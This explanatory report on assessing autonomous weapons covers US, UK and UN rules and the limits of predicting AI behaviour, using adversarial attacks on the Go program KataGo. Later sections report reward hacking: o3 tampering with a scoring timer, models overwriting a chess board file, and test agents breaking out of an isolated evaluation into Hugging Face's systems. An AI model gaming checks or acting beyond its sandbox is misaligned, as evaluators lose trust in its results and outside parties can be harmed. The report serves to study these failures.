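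The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review. These include operator-supervised defences that protect a crewed ship or a base from sudden attack, provided they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A waiver is most likely in wartime, when testers have the least time and the weapon is about to be used against a real enemy. A later revision could change these rules, so assessors who rely on the directive should record which version they used.

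### The Pentagon's guidance on testing AI

The directive sets out what testers must show, and separate guidance covers how to test AI. The Pentagon's AI office divides the work into four parts: testing the trained model alone, then the model inside the weapon, then the weapon with its crew, and then the whole combination in realistic operations. In late 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office added a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook on testing during development followed in early 2025.

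Splitting up the tests helps locate a fault. The munition's recogniser might score 99% on stored pictures but do worse in flight because the engine shakes the camera. Or the munition might work well in flight, but its crew might misread the display and search the wrong valley. A single score from a field exercise would show that something had gone wrong, but not which part to fix.

The guidance lets each weapon programme set its own passing thresholds. This is reasonable up to a point, since a torpedo and a drone need different ones. But the programme office that sets the thresholds also wants the weapon to succeed, and testers usually only report their results, while other officials decide whether the weapon enters service.

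### Britain's JSP 936

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its lawyers review new weapons under Article 36. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a set of internal rules for all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they are building, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

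For the munition, this would add questions that a weapons lawyer might not raise, such as whether the training images over-represent one kind of terrain and whether operators understand what the recogniser can and cannot do. JSP 936 also covers software that recommends targets to people, which falls outside the American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider Britain's 2024 guidance a stronger foundation than the American directive. They credit it with proposing certification, third-party audits and bans on delegating certain decisions to machines. But they say it is not a binding regulatory framework, and it leaves open how to validate an adaptive model or where to limit behaviour that might escalate a conflict. Ministry of Defence staff must follow the ministry's internal rules, but a civilian harmed by a British weapon could not enforce them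 as law.

### The Geneva text

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS comes closer to the purpose of an autonomy impact assessment than anything in the national rules, because it would ban the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

A force would have to both anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. The munition's crew can limit its effects by restricting it to 20 square kilometres and one hour, but they cannot anticipate those effects without knowing what vehicles are in the area. Another crew may know that the area contains a busy road but have no way to keep the munition from attacking a lorry on it. Because the test depends on the circumstances, it could permit a weapon in one valley and prohibit it in the next. The draft takes its standard of foresight from existing law, so it does not settle how confident users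 have to be. It also does not name anyone to check their forecast.

The draft also lists steps for states to take before they deploy such a weapon:

- They should conduct legal reviews, and repeat them after modifications with a significant effect on targeting.
- They should test the weapon, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".
- They should train operators and commanders.
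- They should reduce bias in the data, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objected to the word "should", arguing that legal reviews are already an obligation under Article 36 and that all provisions to prevent harm in a binding treaty ought to become legal requirements. By early September 2026, the paragraph on reviews read "must", qualified by a reference to states' legal obligations. In the United Nations transcript from 4 September, Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, said that each state would conduct these reviews according to its own obligations. On that reading, the change to "must" does not create a duty to review weapons for states that don't already have one.

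### How realistic the tests must be

States also disagreed over the wording of the paragraph on testing. According to the ICRC's August working paper, the July 2026 draft called for testing in "realistic and variable" operational environments. Delegates debating the text on 2 September noted that both adjectives were no longer there. Australia and Mexico wanted "realistic" back, and Ukraine insisted that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", because a developer may be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means.

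Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued in a joint statement that, without the word "variable", the text would tolerate tests in a narrow range of settings that do not reflect where a force will use the weapon. The munition's maker could comply by running 10,000 simulated flights over the same dry farmland at noon. The two institutions suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. Their wording would be more useful to assessors than "realistic", because a simulation can look lifelike and still leave out the weather, vehicles and people of the place where the munition will fly.

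### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The December draft did not contain the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" or "explainability". By July, according to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required all four in how the weapons operate. The ICRC saw this paragraph and the ban on unforeseeable effects as jointly implementing the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

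Some delegations doubted that "predictable" and "reliable" were agreed terms of humanitarian law or that states understood them in the same way. The United Arab Emirates and others asked how much predictability and reliability the text required. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the terms. Either qualifier would avoid an impossible demand for perfect prediction but would still leave the required amount unspecified.

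Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use all three widely. She took "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct a system's history, the data behind it and the logic of its outputs. Since that is close to explaining the outputs, Britain proposed to keep only "explainable". Dropping "traceable" would lose something, because investigators may be able to establish from records which software version a weapon was running when it attacked a tractor, and what its camera recorded, even if nobody can explain why the recogniser mistook the tractor for a tank.

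Utrecht University and its partner accepted that the treaties do not list predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that it is implicit in them, because nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without being able to foresee the effects of an attack. They recommended moving the substance of predictability, reliability and traceability into the paragraphs where each applied, so that it would remain even if states deleted the terms themselves. The text already covered predictability in its ban on effects that users cannot anticipate, and reliability in its duty to test. It covered traceability least well, so they proposed a duty to keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned.

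That proposal is probably the most practical in the debate, because an inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a munition keeps a log, while states can disagree indefinitely about what "traceable" means.

### What survived in September

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he kept the disputed terms because they mattered to many delegations, and added wording to clarify what they required. He also weakened one duty, so that states would no longer have to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and likely effects, only that these "can be understood", because understanding is hard to ensure. Under the revised wording, a force might comply by writing a clear manual for the munition, even if the crew using it had not read the manual.

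The chair deleted a paragraph from the December version under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. Some delegations rejected the verb "shall" as treaty language. The chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had, so he left the subject for a future negotiation. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. For assessments, it shifts attention towards the moment of use. By then, a force may have bought thousands of munitions and will be reluctant to conclude that it cannot use them.

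The group adopted its final report by consensus late on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair summarised the report a week later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, according to the meeting's transcript. The report kept the characterisation of autonomous weapons and the statement that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions. It also kept the requirement of human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The risk measures are based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

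His summary did not give the wording of the ban on unforeseeable effects or mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability, so it does not show whether these passages changed during the last night of negotiations. They may have, because Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced important deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

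### The November conference

The report then went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group had been meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The push failed shortly before 5am on 21 November, after an all-night session. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

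States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" rather than to "negotiate" one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The work will take two years, and the expert group may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument remained open. Løvold, who criticizes the outcome, expects further delaying tactics when a later meeting has to decide.

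The main positions had been known for months. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

American objections in September were more technical. The US delegate thought the draft handled prohibitions and regulation well and was a sound basis for more work, but he wanted it to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law. The United States joined the consensus on the report, but by November it and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

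On the other side, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in August ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, 66 of them parties to the convention. The ICRC considered the July draft sufficient to start negotiations in 2027, though it wanted to add the ban on weapons that target people. After the conference, it regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. A large majority of states evidently wants new rules, but the objectors include two of the states most able to build the weapons. A treaty without them would leave many of the most important assessments to national procedures.

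### Thresholds and shared standards

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who work mainly at Harvard and the US Army War College, think that the existing rules share a technical weakness that a treaty would not automatically fix. The rules state principles, such as human oversight or the reduction of bias, without metrics that testers could use to check them. Neither the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" nor "meaningful human control", which many campaigners prefer, comes with a measure of how much judgment or control is enough.

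In the earlier invented example, the munition had a 26% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle on a flight over an area without tanks, and any competent reviewer would reject it. If retraining cut that chance to 0.5%, one reviewer might approve the munition and another refuse it, and both could cite Article 36, the directive or JSP 936 in support.

The researchers want states to develop shared standards for validating weapons that depend on AI. These would include performance benchmarks, thresholds for how well a system must work when conditions change, and rules for documenting failures that appear only after deployment. One such threshold might require that the munition's false-alarm rate no more than double when testers move it from European farmland to terrain it has not encountered before. The researchers would prioritize performance in real conditions over interpretability (how well people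 can follow a model's reasoning) because nobody has a good standard for measuring interpretability in complex models.

Their standards would apply to any military system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions about lethal force, including software that only advises people. They would not cover the older Harpy, because it follows simple, predictable rules. This boundary is sensible because it follows the source of the technical risk, but an autonomy impact assessment would still have to cover the Harpy, since its users may not know what else in the area could trigger it.

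A voluntary consortium of states would write the standards and keep revising them, somewhat as engineers revise internet protocols. The researchers prefer this to a fixed treaty, which might be outdated within a few years. Each government would test its weapons with its own staff, so it could join without revealing how the weapons work. This makes the proposal more acceptable to armies. The researchers hope the consortium could verify compliance, but auditors who cannot see a government's test data can do little more than check that it followed the procedure. A state with a badly tested weapon could also decline to join.

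Another problem is that developers will tune their systems to pass any published benchmark. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly adjusting a model to one test setting can make it worse in others, including settings that appeared in its training data. A standard would therefore have to include tests that developers have not seen, and somebody would have to keep replacing them.

Many defence officials hold that new rules are unnecessary. They see AI weapons as a continuation of earlier automation and argue that directives such as 3000.09 already require testing, training and robust design. Humanitarian law applies whatever the technology, so a commander already may not use a munition that cannot distinguish tanks from tractors. They also value flexible terms such as "appropriate", because weapons are used in different conditions. A ship's gun that has to stop a missile within seconds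 cannot wait for an operator's approval. An error rate that is acceptable over open sea would be unacceptable in a town, so a single limit for both would either keep the ship from defending itself or endanger the town.

These are good arguments against a single limit for all weapons, and against assuming that careless use is lawful until a new treaty prohibits it. They are weaker arguments against shared methods of measurement. States could agree on how to measure a false-alarm rate on unfamiliar terrain, and each could still set different limits for the ship and the munition. The Pentagon could write such a method into its own directive to give the senior officials something specific to approve or refuse.

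## Why is AI behaviour hard to predict even in restricted domains?

A shared method for measuring errors helps only if a weapon's measured behaviour carries over to untested situations. The board game Go is about the easiest place to check this, because its rules fit on a page and both players see the whole board. The best programs have been stronger than any person for years, yet KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, had a flaw that let a strong amateur who knew about it win almost every game. KataGo's users apparently missed the flaw for about three years.

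Developers can't check how a Go program will play in every position, even though they know all the rules. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the largest board anyone has rigorously solved is 5×5, or possibly 5×6. The standard board is 19×19 and allows roughly $10^{172}$ positions. Developers therefore have to judge a program from a sample of games, much as testers judge a munition from a sample of flights.

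### How researchers beat KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a list of plausible moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and corrects the first estimates. KataGo learns by playing itself. The network adjusts to match the search results, which makes the search stronger.

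Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, so it planned against this opponent rather than against good play in general. The researchers could run the network on any position, but they did not use its internal numbers.

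The researchers' first attacking program won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, territory earns nothing if an enemy stone remains in it, even if that stone cannot avoid capture. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory and induced it to pass too early. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

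They repeated the attack on the patched version and got a very different opponent. This one lures KataGo into building a large group of stones that closes on itself in a loop, then captures the whole group. The patch made little difference to this attack, which also worked against KataGo as its users normally ran it:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
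| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helps, but nobody could run enough of it to remove the problem. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a state.

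KataGo's estimates of its winning chances gave no useful warning that it was about to lose. In a typical lost game, the estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the capture. This is worrying for an assessor who hopes to use a system's confidence to detect failures.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that ordinary amateurs beat it, but a person can learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. In a forum post in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games and describes him as a strong amateur. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

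Pelrine is not a beginner, so his results do not show that a novice could do the same. But he is far weaker than KataGo, and he could win because the attack is a general plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves. He only had to steer the game into one kind of position that KataGo evaluated very badly, though people find it fairly easy to judge.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's flaw. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and would be expected to win none. People who had learned to use the method themselves also beat several other leading programs with it.

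### Why a loop of stones causes the error

In Go, a group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Wu describes a rule of thumb for telling a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the four corner points around it the opponent holds. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group in a loop. Beginners get this wrong too, but usually understand once somebody explains it.

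KataGo had no such explanation and very few examples. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the attack, a KataGo developer points out that loops are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. Loops also vary in size, in the number and kind of their eyes, and in the state of the groups inside and outside them. Each combination can need a different response, and skill at ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to fights involving loops.

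Wang and colleagues found some trace of this in the network's internal activity. They compared its activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed loop and the other with a broken loop. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply in the 26th. This links the error to the loop being closed, but does not explain how the network reaches the wrong answer.

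### Attempts to train the flaw away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with loops. Within months, the original attacker won fewer than one game in 50 against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computation as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move, still using loops but in a slightly different way.

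Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, including the developers' own method of practising from hand-made positions. Retraining the original attacker with 8% of the defender's computing raised its win rate against the improved KataGo from zero to 92%. A retrained attacker won 56% of games even against a May 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

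The researchers also found an attack that used no loops. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions then forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against a version from December 2023 at a moderate search setting. KataGo's developer attributes the error to the same shape being harmless in nearly all real games. When he switched between versions of the repetition rule, the network's predictions for these positions did not change, although the correct answer did. The network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, but training had not taught it to use that information.

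To test another defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. That attacker had used 26% as much computing as the defender. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

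They also tried a different type of network. KataGo's was convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighbouring points, and many people suspected that this was why it misjudged large loops. A transformer can relate any point on the board directly to any other. The researchers trained what they describe as the first transformer-based Go program of professional strength, and an adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5%. They now suspect that the weakness comes from learning through self-play, since a program that plays only itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

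### Where Go stands now

According to Wu, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions that exposed the flaw, after seeing many more examples, but the underlying research problem is "still unsolved". In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a partial improvement by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, their network reduced the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. An attacker trained against the new network would be a harder test, because those games were fixed in advance and Tseng and colleagues had already found that fixed attacks are easy to defend against.

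KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new network against newly trained attackers, so it is too early to say whether the flaw has been fixed.

In ordinary play, people still need a handicap to beat KataGo. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it 2–1 in July 2026, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given KataGo a nine-stone advantage and won. The programs and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the eleven-stone difference between the two handicaps is enormous. A system's strength against opponents who play well is a poor guide to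 how it will do against someone who has looked for its particular weakness.

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions that allow for predictable failures. Nobody could forecast when KataGo would go wrong before the attack, but anyone who knew about loops in 2023 could do so fairly well. Assessors of a weapon can plan around a failure they know of, for instance by forbidding the conditions that cause it. Their forecast is spoiled by failures that no one has looked for hard enough to find.

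### A learned goal that differs from the intended one

KataGo at least pursued its developers' intended goal of winning. Some systems learn a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles. The program received a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. It learned to play very well.

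The researchers then placed the coin randomly. The character still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies competently, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. The training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, so nobody could have distinguished the two from scores on those levels. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the trained programs missed it less often.

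They found the same thing in a maze where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still tended to go to that corner. In another game, the character needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the character collected many more than it could use.

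These were small programs in toy worlds, and the researchers had set up the coincidences on purpose. The experiments are informative because the researchers knew both goals in each case and could separate them with one change. A developer who has not noticed that two things always occur together in the training data will not think of making that change. The failure is also worse than a loss of skill. A character that can no longer jump falls into the first hole, whereas this one stays skilful while doing the wrong thing. Similarly, a munition that has learned the wrong target but has an intact guidance system would still hit something.

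### Exploiting the scoring rule

Developers cannot directly reward what they want, so they reward something they can compute, and a system may earn that reward in a way they did not foresee. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The boat never finished the race. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players on average.

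The learning worked, in that the program did well on the measure its developers had given it. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that it raced better than people do. KataGo failed in a related way when it passed early, which let the attacker win on the official count with a position that human players would have judged lost.

More capable systems have found subtler ways to do this. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described testing OpenAI's o3 model on programming and research tasks. On one set of tasks, the model gamed the scoring in about 30% of 128 attempts, for example by tampering with the timer meant to measure its program's speed. On another, much larger set, it did so in 0.7% of attempts. METR thought this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set but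 not in the second. An assessor who used the rate from one set to predict the rate in the other would have been wrong by a factor of about 40.

It can also be hard to tell where a restricted domain ends. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win at chess against a very strong program. Some of the models overwrote the file that stored the position of the pieces instead of trying to outplay the program. Chess has a closed set of moves, but the models had access to a computer, which let them do many other things. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that July. A test is a restricted domain only if the system cannot act outside it, and someone has to check that separately from how the system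 performs inside it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with the same test scores can behave differently in use. If a developer trains the same image recogniser ten times, changing only the random starting numbers, and all ten versions score the same on the test pictures, it may still matter a great deal which one goes into the munition.

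They trained 50 copies of a standard image recogniser that differed only in this way. On the usual test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. They then tested the copies on pixelated versions of the pictures. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, which was to be expected, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, 24 times as large. If the scores followed a bell curve, most copies would score between 15% and 25%. Scores on the usual test did not show which copies would be near the top of that range.

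This happens because many different sets of internal numbers fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces depends partly on chance. The researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the test do not specify the model closely enough. They found the same pattern in a medical system that checks photographs of the retina for signs of eye disease. Copies that were equally accurate on pictures from familiar cameras differed in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera not used in training.

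Underspecification is a separate problem from systems doing worse in unfamiliar conditions, and the distinction matters a great deal for target recognition. A developer might know that fog will make the recogniser worse, and by how much on average, but not know how fog will affect the copy inside a particular munition. The developer can find out how serious the problem is, at fairly little expense, by training several copies and running the same stress tests on each. If the copies disagree widely, the ordinary test does not determine how the system will behave, and results for one copy should not be assumed to hold for another.

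### The test set-up changes the result

The same model can produce very different results depending on the system around it. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained played against a version of KataGo, a Go program, that had been through nine rounds of defence. The attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 with the same network. Reporting only one of these figures could make the network look either broken or almost secure.

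A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. A language model takes the test through a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the puzzle, keeps track of what has happened and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

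The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because every model gets the same harness. Someone who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra will do in a product needs the figure for that product's harness, which may be neither of these. Similarly, the score for the munition's recogniser applies to the recogniser combined with a particular camera, image compression, processor and confidence threshold. A contractor who installs a slower processor, so that the recogniser processes five frames per second instead of 20, has changed the tested system without changing the model. Assessors should therefore treat a score without a full description of the set-up as incomplete evidence.

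### What the impossibility arguments prove

These results are all experimental, and better engineering might remove some of the failures. Some writers hold that the difficulty is fundamental. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour.

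Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever issue the command "attack". For any program P, we could then write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and issues the command once P has finished. Checking the new program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

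Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but not one that works on a single program or on a large class of simple ones. The recogniser in the munition always stops after a fixed number of calculations on each picture, and the number of possible pictures is finite, so in principle someone could try them all. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent an assessor from checking the recogniser. The obstacle is the number of possible pictures, which is about $10^{362{,}500}$ for a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

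Engineers can sometimes prove how a small network will behave without testing every input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft would never give certain kinds of bad advice within stated ranges of input. Those networks took only five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A similar proof for the munition would need a mathematical definition of how a tractor appears in camera images, which nobody has.

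Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a system more intelligent than any person will do, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

The argument works at best for a person predicting unaided. The program that beat KataGo was a far weaker player, yet it predicted KataGo's replies well enough to win because it could run KataGo's network. Someone with a copy of a system can often find out what it will do in a given situation by running it, but they cannot test every situation or know which ones will come up. The proof also does not apply to an image recogniser for a munition, which is not more intelligent than a person in any general sense.

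Yampolskiy accepts that some prediction is possible and that statistical forecasts can be better than chance. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes whose large-scale behaviour is predictable even though nobody can predict their details without running them. He also notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, even though they did not know which moves it would make.

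That comparison is less reassuring for a weapon, because only the result counts in chess and a surprising move along the way harms no one, whereas the munition's moves include the strike itself. A forecast that it will probably destroy a vehicle somewhere in the area could be correct whether the vehicle is a tank or a tractor. Coarse forecasts are useful to assessors if the harm they care about can be measured at that level, such as the total number of civilian vehicles hit in 1,000 flights.

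### How well measured abilities predict success

Such forecasts can be quite good for ordinary conditions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built one for language models. They rated each test question on 18 scales for what it demands, such as specialist knowledge or the number of reasoning steps. They used a model's past results to work out how demanding a question it could handle on each scale, and used the ratings to predict whether it would answer a new question correctly. Microsoft, some of whose researchers took part, said the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

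How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who predicts success every time will be right 80% of the time without knowing which questions it fails. More interestingly, the predictor's lead over rival methods, which learn from the wording of the questions without rating their demands, was largest on unfamiliar material. The researchers tested this by holding back whole types of task, and then whole collections of questions, from training. The result suggests that the scales capture something about why questions are hard, not just which ones resemble past failures.

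A single measure can also predict much of how well AI models perform. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared how long skilled people took on a range of mostly software tasks with how often AI models succeeded at them. The logarithm of the human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. But on tasks rated as messier, meaning they had more features of real work such as unclear goals or changing surroundings, the models did worse than the length of the task would predict. A forecast based on tidy tasks would therefore be too optimistic about messy ones, and combat is among the messiest.

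In his 2026 Go match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo seems to have predicted the AI's overall strength much better than its individual moves. Many experts thought he would do well to win even one game, and some analysts thought he might need six extra stones. Shin chose two. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would favour him. The 2–1 result suggests that his estimate was close, though three games are too few to be sure, and Shin said afterwards that he could not promise to repeat it. But he did not foresee KataGo's second move of the first game, which was so unusual that he said it made a month of preparation useless.

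Shin had studied KataGo for months and was forecasting an ordinary contest of skill. Players often make such forecasts with Elo ratings, which give each player one number, $R$, and predict A's expected score against B as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. The formula has a long record of success in chess and Go, but it assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained. Ratings that fit both results would put KataGo above the attacker and imply that it wins most of their games, but KataGo lost 97% of them at the standard search setting.

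The predictors for language models rest on a similar assumption, that new tasks are hard for the same reasons as old ones. Where no one is trying to make the system fail, assessors can check this by testing the predictor on data they held back, as Zhou and colleagues did. The approach may also help to forecast failures that seldom appear in tests, if they become more common as tasks get harder. It does not protect against an opponent who chooses the task, because the opponent will look for a case where the usual relation between difficulty and success does not hold.

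## What makes a battlefield harder still?

The Go program KataGo lost to an opponent who had looked for its weaknesses, even though it was always given the exact position of every stone. A munition's recogniser has to identify objects through a shaking, dirty camera, and those objects may look unlike anything in its training images.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, traces many failures of military autonomous systems to their data. A system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant and accurate, and resemble the data its developers built and tested it on. Fighting tends to undermine these conditions. Holland Michel argues that some of the resulting failures will be impossible to anticipate. He calls them "known unknowns" because assessors can be sure that some will happen but can't know which.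 In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, he described the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for some of the cases below, where testers had seen the fault years earlier and nobody had fixed it.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A recogniser still produces an answer when a picture is very unlike those it was trained on, but its training gives no reason to expect that answer to be correct. For example, it might rely on the dark strip of shadow under the hull to identify a tank, and that shadow disappears at dusk or in deep snow.

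Developers can test for conditions they foresee, such as dusk and snow, but they can't test every combination. Ten conditions, such as light, season and camera height, with five settings each, give almost 10 million combinations, without counting conditions that nobody thought of. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people. Soldiers would know to watch for this error if tests had revealed it, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

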